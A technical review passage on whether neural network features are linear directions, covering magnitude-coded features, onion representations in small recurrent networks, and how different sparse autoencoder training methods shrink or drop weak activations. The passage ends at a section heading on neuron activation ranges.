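Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority are. He considered the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false. A single magnitude-coded direction would be compatible with the weak version and arguably with the strong one, since "the vast majority" allows exceptions.

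Smith separates both versions of the hypothesis from the monosemanticity assumption, which is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. A defender of the strong version could therefore also argue that the position x = A + 2B is one of the network's variables, with a direction of its own, but not a concept that people would recognize. Magnitude coding would then refute monosemanticity but not the strong hypothesis.

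Smith doubts that a direction has one fixed meaning, and thinks its meaning comes from how the network uses it. In small language models, he found latents that encoded noun number (singular or plural) within one circuit but seemed to have a more specific role on the inputs that activated them most. He did not conclude that they meant anything more specific within that circuit. A latent can therefore have a single meaning in a circuit even if its strongly and weakly activating examples differ, as long as the circuit treats them alike.

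### Treating the position as one number

Three changes to the hypothesis would let it include magnitude coding. The simplest is to say that the network represents one numerical feature, whose value is the position on the line. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of feature value-coding, meaning that it is a real-valued quantity, such as a coordinate or an angle's cosine, that a linear function can estimate. A presence-coding feature, by contrast, is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect.

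Researchers trained a small network on pairs drawn from the 1,000 most populous US cities to predict the compass direction from one to the other. Linear probes fitted to some of the learned city vectors then predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The network's accuracy was 97.9%, and it was still 93.2% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions in the city vectors. It fell to 22.4% when they removed only those directions. The network clearly used the coordinates, which makes sense because subtracting one city's coordinates from another's gives the compass direction between them.

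Prieto and colleagues suggest that features whose meaning depends on magnitude may conflict with mathematical linearity. Doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which belongs to a different angle, and doubling it again gives 1.6, which isn't the cosine of any real angle. Neither result is a stronger version of the original value. The researchers seem right to call this only a possible conflict or exception, because much depends on which property one takes the feature to represent. For example, a larger longitude is a different place, but it is also further east, which is a matter of degree.

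Distances between coordinates are meaningful, unlike distances between values of A + 2B. A place whose longitude is halfway between those of two other places lies halfway between them from east to west. In A + 2B, 2 ("B only") is halfway between 1 ("A only") and 3 ("A and B"), but having only B isn't halfway between having only A and having both.

Treating the position as a number gives a simple description that fits real cases such as the city coordinates, but it gives up the prediction that more of a vector gives more of the same property, which makes sense of steering with a direction. The claim can also become empty, because the position along a direction is always a linear function of the activation. Researchers can refute it only if they define the quantity independently of the activation and predict that later layers use its order and distances.

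Even when a feature is a real quantity, an accurate linear probe is not enough to show that a model represents it along a single direction. In the line-breaking model, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for the 150 counts followed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. The researchers concluded that a single dimension would not have been expressive enough.

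### Allowing a nonlinear decoder

The hypothesis could instead allow a nonlinear function to turn the ranges into separate features. This would be a fairly small change, because Elhage's toy networks already needed a ReLU to remove interference, and three ReLUs are enough to recover A from x.

Prieto and colleagues go further and allow any decoder in their definitions. A set of features is in superposition if their vectors overlap and some decoder recovers each of them accurately. A feature is in nonlinear superposition if no linear decoder is accurate enough. In the A + 2B code, with the four combinations equally common, a line fitted by least squares explains 80% of the variance in B and 20% of the variance in A. (The previous section's estimate of A was constant because it minimized the largest error instead of the average squared error.) If a decoder must explain 90% of the variance to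 be accurate enough, both features are in nonlinear superposition.

The change restores A and B as separate features. It also allows for a network in which one layer could decode A and B and write them to separate directions. The hypothesis would then be false of the activation before that layer and true of the activation after it.

But a category defined by the need for a nonlinear decoder is very broad. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress lists of which words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. With 800 dimensions and a required R² of only 0.5, they classed the 522 most frequent words as linear superposition and 4,073 others as nonlinear. The nonlinear words still had their own vectors, and the ReLU only filtered out interference, so the need for a nonlinear decoder is poor evidence of magnitude coding.

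With no limit on the decoder, the hypothesis would be almost impossible to refute. An image's raw pixels would count as representing a dog, because some function can find the dog in them. A researcher could make the hypothesis easier to test by limiting the decoder to, for example, one hidden layer with a fixed number of ReLUs. This would admit A + 2B but exclude ten features packed along one line, because reading the lowest digit takes more than a thousand ReLUs. Any such limit is partly arbitrary, though it could be based on the size of the layer that actually reads the activation.

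### Giving each range its own origin

Suppose French occupies the range from 1 to 2, Basque from 2 to 3 and Korean from 3 to 4. Each range could be a ray with its own starting point, so French would have strength x − 1 within its range, and Basque x − 2. Unlike the other two changes, this preserves intensity within each range.

Olah allows a shifted origin, but only a single shift that applies to all features. Giving each feature its own shift would loosen the definition much further. At x = 2.5, the activation is 0.5 along the Basque ray and 1.5 along the French one. Reading this as Basque rather than French requires the French ray to end at 2, which makes it a segment. Scaling French far enough still produces Basque. Addition has no clear meaning either, because no range represents a text in both languages.

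Only two rays on a line can share an origin, one in each direction. A code with two meanings can therefore often be treated as an antipodal pair around a shifted origin, but a code with three usually can't. If the three languages were at the points 1, 2 and 3, an origin at 2 would put French at −1, Korean at +1 and Basque at 0. This works only if every text is in one of the three languages, because a text in none of them would also be at 0 and couldn't be distinguished from Basque.

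If each segment of the line has its own origin, the hypothesis becomes more flexible with every boundary a researcher adds, and with enough boundaries it can fit any arrangement of meanings along the line. Researchers can still test it by choosing the boundaries on one set of inputs and checking them on another, or by predicting the strength at which a model's behaviour should change. But the original hypothesis made a prediction for all strengths from the direction alone, while this version requires researchers to use data to find where each meaning ends.

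### Which claims can still fail

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the weak version is barely a scientific hypothesis, because when a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the "some" features the hypothesis covers. They read the strong version as covering every feature, without Smith's allowance for a few exceptions, and on that reading one magnitude-coded feature would refute it.

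Redefining a feature can be legitimate. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes that sorted the pieces into black and white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which might have suggested a nonlinear representation. Probes that sorted them into "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The new feature was defined independently of the network's activations, so the probes for it could have failed. A probe for "the number A + 2B" could not fail in this way, because that feature is only a new name for a position along the direction.

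They propose that every claim should specify a model, a location in it, a feature, a distribution of inputs, a measure of error, a tolerance, and whether the claim concerns formation or use. Formation means that a linear function of the activation predicts the feature within the tolerance, and use means that changing the representation changes the model's output in the corresponding way.

Whether A passes depends on how often each combination of A and B occurs. If the four combinations are equally common, the best single threshold misclassifies a quarter of the inputs, so A fails at a tolerance of 5%. But if B without A makes up only 1% of inputs, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 99% of them correctly and A passes, even though the code is the same. Magnitude coding could therefore go unnoticed in a data set that rarely contains B without A.

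Defenders can reply that a definition need not cover every feature to be useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and cites the success of probes, steering and sparse autoencoders as support. Olah also expected his definitions to change and thought imperfect ones could still be productive. This is a reasonable defence of linear methods, but it doesn't help identify whether a particular direction is an exception. Of the criteria here, intensity as scaling is the most worth keeping for that purpose, because it applies to every strength and magnitude coding directly contradicts it.

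An intervention tests that claim only if some of its inputs already contain A. Adding 1 to the activation turns A on whenever A is absent, whether or not B is present, so a study that tested only inputs lacking A would report complete success. When an input contains A alone, the same addition removes A and produces B.

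## A small recurrent network that tells positions apart by scale

At least one small recurrent network, trained by gradient descent to repeat sequences, has learned a magnitude code. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a single activation vector, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols and then output them in the same order. During the output phase, each token the network produces becomes its next input. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs) with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 entries.

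The hidden state has to record which symbols appeared and where. Giving every combination of symbol and position its own direction would take 30 × 9 = 270 directions (the paper gives 300), far more than the state's 64 dimensions. The smallest networks seem to use one direction per symbol instead, and the strength along that direction marks the position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network recovers the sequence by peeling off one layer at a time, starting with the largest.

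### Gates that close gradually

At each step, a GRU computes a candidate vector u, mostly from the current token, and mixes it into the hidden state h:

new h = (1 − z) × old h + z × u

For each entry, the gate z has a value between 0, which preserves the entry, and 1, which overwrites it. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on.

Suppose the gates are at 0.6 for the first token, 0.2 for the second and 0.05 for the third. The first token enters at strength 0.6, and the next two updates reduce it to 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.46. The second ends at 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and the third at 0.05. If the gates had stayed at 0.5, the strengths would have been 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the newest token would have been the strongest. Closing the gates reverses this order, so the first token, which the network has to output first, is the strongest.

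The network scores every symbol with a weighted sum of the hidden state and outputs the one with the highest score, which is the symbol in the strongest layer. It then receives that symbol as input and can subtract its contribution, which leaves the next symbol as the strongest.

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model that works this way by design. Each token enters at 0.4 times the strength of the one before it, so the strengths are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. The strengths of the later tokens add up to less than 0.4/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.67, so those tokens can't outweigh the first even if they are all the same symbol. Any ratio below 0.5 guarantees this. All five trained copies repeated their validation sequences perfectly.

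With two symbols, K = (1, 0) and M = (0, 1), the toy model stores the sequence K, M, K as (1.16, 0.4). K has the larger value, so the model outputs K and subtracts 1 from it, leaving (0.16, 0.4). It then outputs M, subtracts 0.4, and is left with (0.16, 0), which gives the final K. The strength along K's direction identifies every position that K occupies in a three-token sequence:

| Positions of K | Strength along K's direction |
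|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Third | 0.16 |
| Second | 0.4 |
| Second and third | 0.56 |
| First | 1 |
| First and third | 1.16 |
| First and second | 1.4 |
| All three | 1.56 |

A threshold at 0.8 shows whether K came first. No single threshold shows whether K came second, because the strengths with K in second place (0.4, 0.56, 1.4 and 1.56) lie on both sides of 1 and 1.16, which occur when K is not second. Likewise, no single threshold can recover A from the A + 2B code.

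In sequences without repeated symbols, this can fairly be described as intensity coding, because being early is a matter of degree and a stronger token is an earlier one. The description fits sequences with repeats less well. Strengths of 0.4 and 0.56 both mean that K first occurs in second place, but 0.56 also means that it occurs again in third. Magnitude therefore distinguishes sets of positions, which do not form a scale of more and less.

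### Replacing one token in the stored sequence

To test whether trained networks used such a code, Csordás and colleagues changed one token in the final hidden state and checked whether the network then output the changed sequence. They learned a vector e for each symbol and a scale s for each position j, and replaced the token at position j by computing

h + s × (e_new − e_old), with s = gγʲ + βj + b

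Each entry of the hidden state has its own values of the parameters g, γ, β and b. The exponential term can follow the gradual closing of the gates.

They compared this edit with two tests for ordinary linear storage. For single-token subspaces, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to one position or to none. They replaced a token by copying the dimensions for its position from another sequence's hidden state. For bigram subspaces, they did the same with pairs of neighbouring tokens, since a network could find the next token by looking up the pair that starts with the previous token.

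| Units | Unedited network | Single-token subspaces | Bigram subspaces | Scaled edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At 64 units, the linear tests almost always failed and the scaled edit usually worked. The failures don't seem to be caused by the search method, which can work on networks this small. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit networks that received no feedback from their own outputs, the same method found bigram subspaces that worked 95% of the time.

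As a control, they disabled the learned scaling by fixing γ and β at 1, and success fell to 21%. But under the published formula, the scale still grows by 1 with each position. The control therefore shows that the learned pattern of scaling matters, but a constant scale would have tested more directly whether the edit needs to vary with position. The edit also scales each entry separately, so it can change a token's direction as well as its size. The 87% accuracy is therefore good evidence for a shared code with systematic scaling, but not for directions that stay exactly the same.

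### Why the edit also works at 1,024 units

The large networks had enough room to give each position its own subspace, and the single-token edit worked every time. The behavior of their gates is consistent with this. Different groups of gate entries closed sharply at different steps, so each group preserved the token from its own position.

The scaled edit still reached 94% because it can imitate this arrangement. For example, if the symbol difference is (1, 1) and its two entries are scaled by 2 − j and j − 1, which the formula allows, the edit adds (1, 0) at position 1 and (0, 1) at position 2. These vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, so the "scaling" edit has written to separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which many entries with different decay rates together approximate the sharp closing of the gates.

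According to Csordás and colleagues, their networks without output feedback can't learn an onion representation, because they have no way to peel off a layer. Yet the scaled edit succeeded 98% of the time in these networks at 1,024 units. At 64 units it succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 87% in the networks with feedback. Success with the scaled edit is therefore evidence of an onion representation only where the linear edits fail.

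This is a mild case of a more general problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studied learned maps that match a network's activations to the steps of a hypothesized algorithm, and reports that sufficiently complex maps achieved a near-perfect match even in models that couldn't do the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even some linear maps link causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher was looking for. At 1,024 units, the pattern of the gates supports the linear account independently of any fitted map.

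### Which probes could read the state

Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from the final hidden state of the 64-unit networks. The results depended on whether a probe could remove one token before reading the next.

| Probe | Networks with output feedback | Networks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| Multilayer network, all positions at once | 4% | 95% |
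| New GRU decoder without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| New GRU decoder with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |

The onion probe identifies the strongest token with a small classifier, subtracts that token's vector at the scale for its position, and repeats. It succeeds on both kinds of network, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. The linear probe's failure is stronger evidence, because a linear probe worked on networks of the same size that learned the same task without feedback.

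Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion representation. That seems too strong, because a deep enough network could do the successive subtractions in its own layers. Their evidence covers only the decoders they trained, one of which was right a quarter of the time. Still, the 64-unit state is a clear example of a layer holding information that standard probes miss.

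### How far the result extends

Csordás and colleagues present the network as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but are cautious about how common such codes are. They found that the onion representation was the only account that worked for networks with 48 and 64 units, trained on a single artificial task. Larger networks learned linear subspaces. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that language models could face similar pressure because they represent an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream. Transformers also rescale vectors, which would be a further obstacle to such codes.

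The task also suits the code unusually well. The network needs its tokens in a fixed order, and an onion representation makes them available in that order or its reverse. To read the fifth token first, a network would have to work through the four stronger layers above it. Language models often need to retrieve information in an order they can't predict when they store it, so the fixed order is probably a more serious restriction than the size of the networks.

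Numerical precision limits the length of the sequence. In the 16-bit format that Csordás and colleagues tried, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. With a ratio of 0.4, the eighth token has a strength of 0.0016, so adding it to an entry already near 1 would change nothing. The trained networks still worked in this format, perhaps because they spread the code over many redundant entries. Their maximum capacity is unknown.

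### The same scheme in other recurrent networks

The closest follow-up, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026), studied an LSTM, another gated recurrent network, that repeats English words one phoneme (speech sound) at a time. Each phoneme changed the network's state most at the start of a word and less at later positions. This decline was learned, since the size of the change stayed flat in untrained networks. But the direction of a given phoneme's change also rotated with position, so that its directions at distant positions were nearly perpendicular. For edits that turned real words into non-words, the scaling formula from the GRU study succeeded 65% of the time, and a decaying scale combined with a rotation succeeded 73% of the time. An edit with only one number per position, which can't turn a phoneme's direction,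 succeeded 64% of the time. That suggests the separate scales for each entry added little here, and that the rotation carried information that scale alone did not. Subspaces for single positions never worked on these edits. The evidence comes from one trained network, and Momeni and colleagues do not claim that other sizes or designs would learn the same code. Responses in human auditory cortex also changed less from one phoneme to the next later in a word, but this correlation doesn't show that the brain uses the difference to track position.

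Other researchers describe similar networks without giving magnitude a special role. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) approximate hidden states with tensor products, which multiply every entry of a token's vector by every entry of its position's vector and sum the results over all tokens. In Zhang and McCoy's 256-unit networks, which copied or reversed six tokens, the decoder produced the right sequence at least 99.9% of the time when it received this approximation in place of the real state. The same formula can also express an onion representation. If the position vectors are the single numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16, it reproduces the toy model exactly, so we can't tell from a good fit whether a network marks position by direction or by scale.

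Zhang and McCoy's linear probes provide weak evidence of layering. In the GRU that copied its input, the probes identified the first token 100% of the time and the last 95%. In the GRU that reversed its input, they identified the first token only 59% of the time and the last 100%. In both cases, the token that the network had to output first was the easiest to identify. This could happen because the network stored that token at the largest magnitude, or because it gave that token a cleaner subspace.

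## How faithfully sparse autoencoders report magnitude

Csordás and colleagues knew which symbols to look for in their recurrent networks, but researchers studying language models rarely know in advance which directions matter, so they often train an SAE to find some. They then treat each latent's strength as a measurement. The training method affects how accurate that measurement is, and the errors are worst for weak activations, where a second meaning could most easily go unnoticed.

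### How a penalty shrinks a strength

Consider an SAE with a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1, and an activation at position a along that direction. If the latent reports a strength of f, the squared reconstruction error is (a − f)². The usual sparsity penalty, called L1, adds the strength multiplied by a constant L, so training minimizes

(a − f)² + Lf

The slope of this expression with respect to f is −2(a − f) + L, which is zero at f = a − L/2. Strengths can't be negative, so the best value is

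f = max(a − L/2, 0)

At L = 1, true levels of 1 and 2 become 0.5 and 1.5, and any level at or below 0.5 becomes 0. Wright and Sharkey derived this constant reduction in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024) and pointed out that it eliminates weak features. Statisticians already knew the effect from the Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty.

The formula assumes that the encoder can produce the best strength for every input. A ReLU encoder can do that here, with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.5. An encoder without a bias can only multiply a by a fixed gain s. Its average loss is

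(1 − s)² E[a²] + L s E[a]

where E is the average over inputs that contain the feature. This is smallest at

s = 1 − L E[a] / (2E[a²])

If levels 1 and 2 are equally common, E[a] is 1.5 and E[a²] is 2.5. At L = 1 the gain is 0.7, so the latent's activations are 0.7 and 1.4. In a real SAE, the bias must also keep out interference from other features, so a trained latent's shrinkage may combine subtraction and scaling.

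Subtraction raises the ratio between the two levels from 2 to 3 without changing the gap, while scaling narrows the gap to 0.7 and leaves the ratio at 2. The levels stay separate either way, so a researcher who plotted the latent's strengths would still see two clusters. Shrinkage therefore doesn't hide a magnitude code unless one of the levels is at or below L/2.

Shrinkage can still change how the model interprets an activation. Suppose French texts are at position 1, Basque texts are at position 2, and later layers treat anything above 1.5 as Basque. If a researcher replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, subtracting 0.5 moves Basque texts to 1.5, and scaling by 0.7 moves them to 1.4. In either case, later layers would no longer treat them as Basque, even though the SAE had found the right direction.

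### Shrinkage in a small language model

Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70m, a small language model. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, and their penalty constant is 0.002, so the formula predicts that each strength falls by 0.002 × 512/2, or about 0.51. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions had less than 90% of the original activations' norm on average.

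They then froze the encoders, gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor, and trained these factors and the decoder without the penalty. This reduced the reconstruction error by 9% and the extra perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output by 24%. Training only the scaling factors reduced the reconstruction error by 6% and the extra perplexity by 16%.

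The corrections provide a rough test of the formula. If every latent loses the same amount, weak latents need larger scaling factors, but the amount added back should not depend on strength. In the layer that Wright and Sharkey examined most closely, the logarithm of a latent's average strength had a correlation of −0.71 with its scaling factor but only −0.08 with the amount added back. The formula also predicts that a latent's frequency shouldn't matter, but frequency had correlations of 0.79 with the scaling factor and 0.57 with the amount added back. These correlations compare different latents, so they don't show that weak and strong activations of the same latent lose equal amounts.

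One scaling factor per latent can't reverse a subtraction. If a latent activates at 0.5 and 1.5 when the true levels are 1 and 2, the best single factor is 1.4, which gives 0.7 and 2.1, so the weak level is still too low and the strong one is now too high.

### Separating detection from size

An SAE's encoder has to detect which latents are active and estimate their magnitudes. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Their gated encoder computes one weighted sum per latent and uses it twice. The gate adds a bias and switches the latent on if the result is positive. The magnitude path rescales the same sum, adds a different bias and applies a ReLU. The latent's activation equals the magnitude path's value when the gate is on and 0 otherwise.

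Gradient descent can't train the gate through its on/off switch, which has no slope, so the gate needs its own training signal. Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's value before the switch, and also train these values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. With a single latent, the gate's value therefore minimizes the same expression as before and shrinks to a − L/2. At L = 1, levels 1 and 2 produce gate values of 0.5 and 1.5, which are positive and open the gate. The magnitude path then outputs 1 and 2, because the penalty doesn't apply to it. A level of 0.4 is below L/2, so the gate stays closed. Gating restores the size of the levels that open the gate, but in this example it removes the same weak levels as an ordinary SAE.

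Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with a bias γ, defined so that dividing the SAE's reconstructions by γ gives the best match to the original activations. For the reports of 0.5 and 1.5, γ is about 0.71. In a one-layer language model and in Pythia-2.8B, γ was close to 1 for gated SAEs, while for ordinary SAEs it was lower and fell further as the penalty increased.

This is good evidence that gating corrects the average size of reconstructions, but γ can't show whether a weak level is missing. An SAE that reconstructed level 2 correctly but output 0 for level 1 would also have a γ of exactly 1, because no rescaling could improve its reconstructions. γ is also an average over whole vectors, so a few very large entries can dominate it.

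The penalty had other effects besides shrinkage. In another experiment, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an ordinary SAE's directions and trained only a new scale and shift for each latent. This eliminated the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the gated SAEs' improvement in reconstruction, which suggests that the gated SAEs had also learned better directions. Strength measured along a slightly wrong direction includes contributions from other features, which adjusting its size can't remove.

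### Competition between latents

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK encoder computes a weighted sum for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes only the reconstruction error, so nothing systematically pushes the surviving strengths down.

Whether a weak activation survives now depends on the other latents. With k = 2, a latent at strength 1 survives alongside strengths of 5 and 0.5 but disappears alongside 5 and 6. The weak activations that survive therefore come disproportionately from inputs where few other latents are strongly active, and a researcher who finds a common property among them might only have found a property of such inputs.

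Gao and colleagues also rescaled every activation to a norm of 1 before encoding it. The autoencoder's latents therefore measure strength relative to the whole vector, so two activations that differ only in norm produce identical latent strengths.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes forcing every token to use exactly k latents as likely suboptimal. BatchTopK, a later variant, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. A weak activation can then be kept on an input with many strong latents, but it has to outrank activations from the rest of the batch.

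Gao and colleagues list the removal of small activations as an advantage because it makes randomly chosen examples of a latent's activity more consistent. They also generated explanations of latents as patterns of tokens. These explanations covered a share of the latents' activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK SAEs as for comparable ReLU SAEs, with only slightly lower precision. They took this as evidence that TopK produces fewer spurious activations, which may well be true for most latents. But removing weak activations would improve the same scores even if those activations had a coherent meaning of their own.

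### A fixed price for each active latent

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount L to the loss for each active latent, regardless of its strength. With a single latent, outputting a level of *a* removes an error of *a*² and adds L, so it lowers the loss only when *a* is greater than √L. At L = 1.5, the best threshold is about 1.22, so the latent outputs 2 for level 2 and 0 for level 1.

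The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change to it usually doesn't change the loss on a given input. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of the average loss from inputs whose values fall within a narrow window around the current threshold. The threshold falls if keeping the latent active on those inputs reduces the error by more than the penalty adds to the loss, and rises if it reduces the error by less. Training therefore preserves a weak level only if it improves the reconstruction enough, regardless of what that level means.

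One illustration of the JumpReLU's benefit uses a latent whose values are high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes positive, when the feature is absent. A ReLU lets the low positive values through. A more negative bias would remove them but would also shrink the high ones. A JumpReLU removes the low values and leaves the high ones unchanged. The illustration assumes that all the low values are false positives. If they represented another property, the distribution could look the same, and the JumpReLU would discard that information.

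The table shows how each method would report three true levels along one direction. The TopK rows assume k = 1 and one competing latent on a perpendicular direction.

| Method | Level 0.4 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, L1 penalty with L = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gated, L = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| TopK, competitor at 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| TopK, competitor at 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, L0 penalty with L = 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

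### Solving for the strengths again

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage with a refinement procedure they credit to earlier methods such as k-SVD and the relaxed Lasso. They ran the encoder to find which latents were active, then held that set and the decoder fixed while they searched for the non-negative strengths that minimized reconstruction error. In the example with one latent and an L1 penalty, this would restore 0.5 and 1.5 to 1 and 2. Refinement raised the average strength in their ReLU SAEs but not in their TopK SAEs. It closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two, so the ReLU SAEs must also have had worse directions or chosen worse sets of latents.

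*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a toy network with known features. The network compressed 32 features, each present 5% of the time, into eight dimensions and represented 22 of the features well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and compared two that used about four latents per input.

| SAE | Reduction in error after refinement | Average change in active strengths |
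|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The L1 result is clear evidence of shrinkage. The TopK strengths had no average bias, but refinement still removed almost two thirds of the error, so many individual strengths must have been too high or too low, and these errors cancelled out on average. Such scatter can make separate levels harder to find than shrinkage does, because subtracting a constant shifts two clusters equally, while scatter can make them overlap. Whether it does depends on the absolute size of the errors, which these percentages don't show.

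Refinement also can't reactivate a latent that the encoder has set to zero. A weak level that falls outside the top k or below a threshold therefore stays at zero, and the test doesn't count this as shrinkage.

Refined strengths can also differ from the true ones. Suppose one feature has strength 2 on (1, 0) and another has strength 1 on (0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (2.6, 0.8). If only the first latent is active, refinement sets it to 2.6, which includes 0.6 from the second feature. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the gated SAE paper, mentions a related concern from Bricken and colleagues, that powerful decomposition algorithms may find features that the language model could not access. The strength that best reconstructs an activation may likewise differ from the one that later layers use.

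### One latent for both signs

Antipodal pairs cause a different problem, because the latents of an ordinary SAE can't be negative. In Bal's TopK SAE with k = 4, a single latent lay along the line shared by two antipodal features, pointing almost exactly opposite to the second (a cosine similarity of −0.9997). It activated on every test input that contained the first feature and on none that contained the second. When Bal gave the latent a negative strength, the toy network's output for the second feature rose, so the network used both directions along the line, but the SAE could report only one. The SAE missed two of the 22 well-represented features for this reason.

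*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) describes an SAE whose latents can have negative strengths. Each latent has a dead zone around zero in which it is off. On either side of the zone, it outputs a signed strength along the same decoder direction. The edges of the zone determine whether the latent is active, but the latent doesn't subtract them from its strength. For the antipodal code h = x₁ − x₂, one sign-aware latent could output either 0.7 or −0.7, whereas an ordinary SAE would need two latents.

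At three sites in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, sign-aware SAEs with 16,384 latents reconstructed activations about as well as gated SAEs with 32,768. With 64 active latents per token, the differences in R² ranged from −0.008 to +0.022. Across the sign-aware SAEs, the share of latents active often enough on both the positive and negative sides to calibrate each side separately ranged from 4% to 77%.

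In a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues found that the positive and negative sides of a latent rarely had meanings that people could name as opposites. The sign may therefore indicate which of two unrelated properties is present, rather than a position on one scale. But the SAE itself may have packed unrelated features into one latent, which Wieciech and colleagues acknowledge can inflate their count. Allowing negative strengths also doesn't separate two levels on the same side of zero, and a weak level can still fall into the dead zone.

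### Why SAEs don't split a direction by magnitude

If French texts are at position 1 along a direction and Basque texts are at position 2, an SAE with a separate latent for each language would make the magnitude code obvious. None of these training objectives rewards that solution. A latent's value before its activation function changes linearly with position, so if it is 0 at position 0 and 1 at position 1, it is 2 at position 2. The latent that reconstructs French perfectly therefore also reconstructs Basque perfectly, leaving no error for a second latent to reduce.

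The cost of adding a second latent anyway depends on the objective:

- With an L0 penalty, a second active latent costs an extra L on every Basque text.
- With an L1 penalty, splitting a strength of 2 into 1 + 1 leaves the total unchanged, so there is no extra cost but also no benefit.
- With TopK, the second latent takes one of the k places. To displace the first latent on Basque texts, it would need a strength above 2, which would make the reconstruction worse.

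In all three cases, the second latent also takes a dictionary slot that could have represented another feature. An SAE with binary latents would be an exception, because one latent couldn't reproduce both levels.

SAEs do split features for other reasons. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes how a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra, geometry and other branches as the dictionary grows. The general latent can then fail to activate where it should, because a more specific latent has absorbed its direction. Sparsity encourages this because, if an algebra text contains both a mathematics direction and an algebra direction, representing them separately takes two active latents, while a single latent along their sum takes one. Representing French or Basque already takes only one active latent, so giving each language its own would not increase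 sparsity.

Absorption can also produce misleadingly weak activations. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that when the relative magnitudes of co-occurring features vary, a latent for the main feature sometimes activates weakly instead of staying off. A researcher could mistake these activations for a low level of the feature with its own meaning, when the feature is present at full strength and another latent accounts for most of it.

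If French and Basque texts also differ along other directions, an SAE may learn separate latents from those differences. Otherwise, both languages would share one latent, with activation strengths in two clusters, and a label based on its strongest examples would cover only Basque. A lack of separate latents is therefore not evidence against magnitude coding.

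## What neurons and latents respond to at different activation levels

An SAE would tend to give French and Basque one shared latent even if a network used magnitude to tell them apart, but sorting texts by activation strength could still reveal the separate ranges. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that trained language models have such ranges. The paper studies "neurons", its term for single entries of the residual stream, each of which is a direction along one coordinate axis.

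### Ranges within a single neuron

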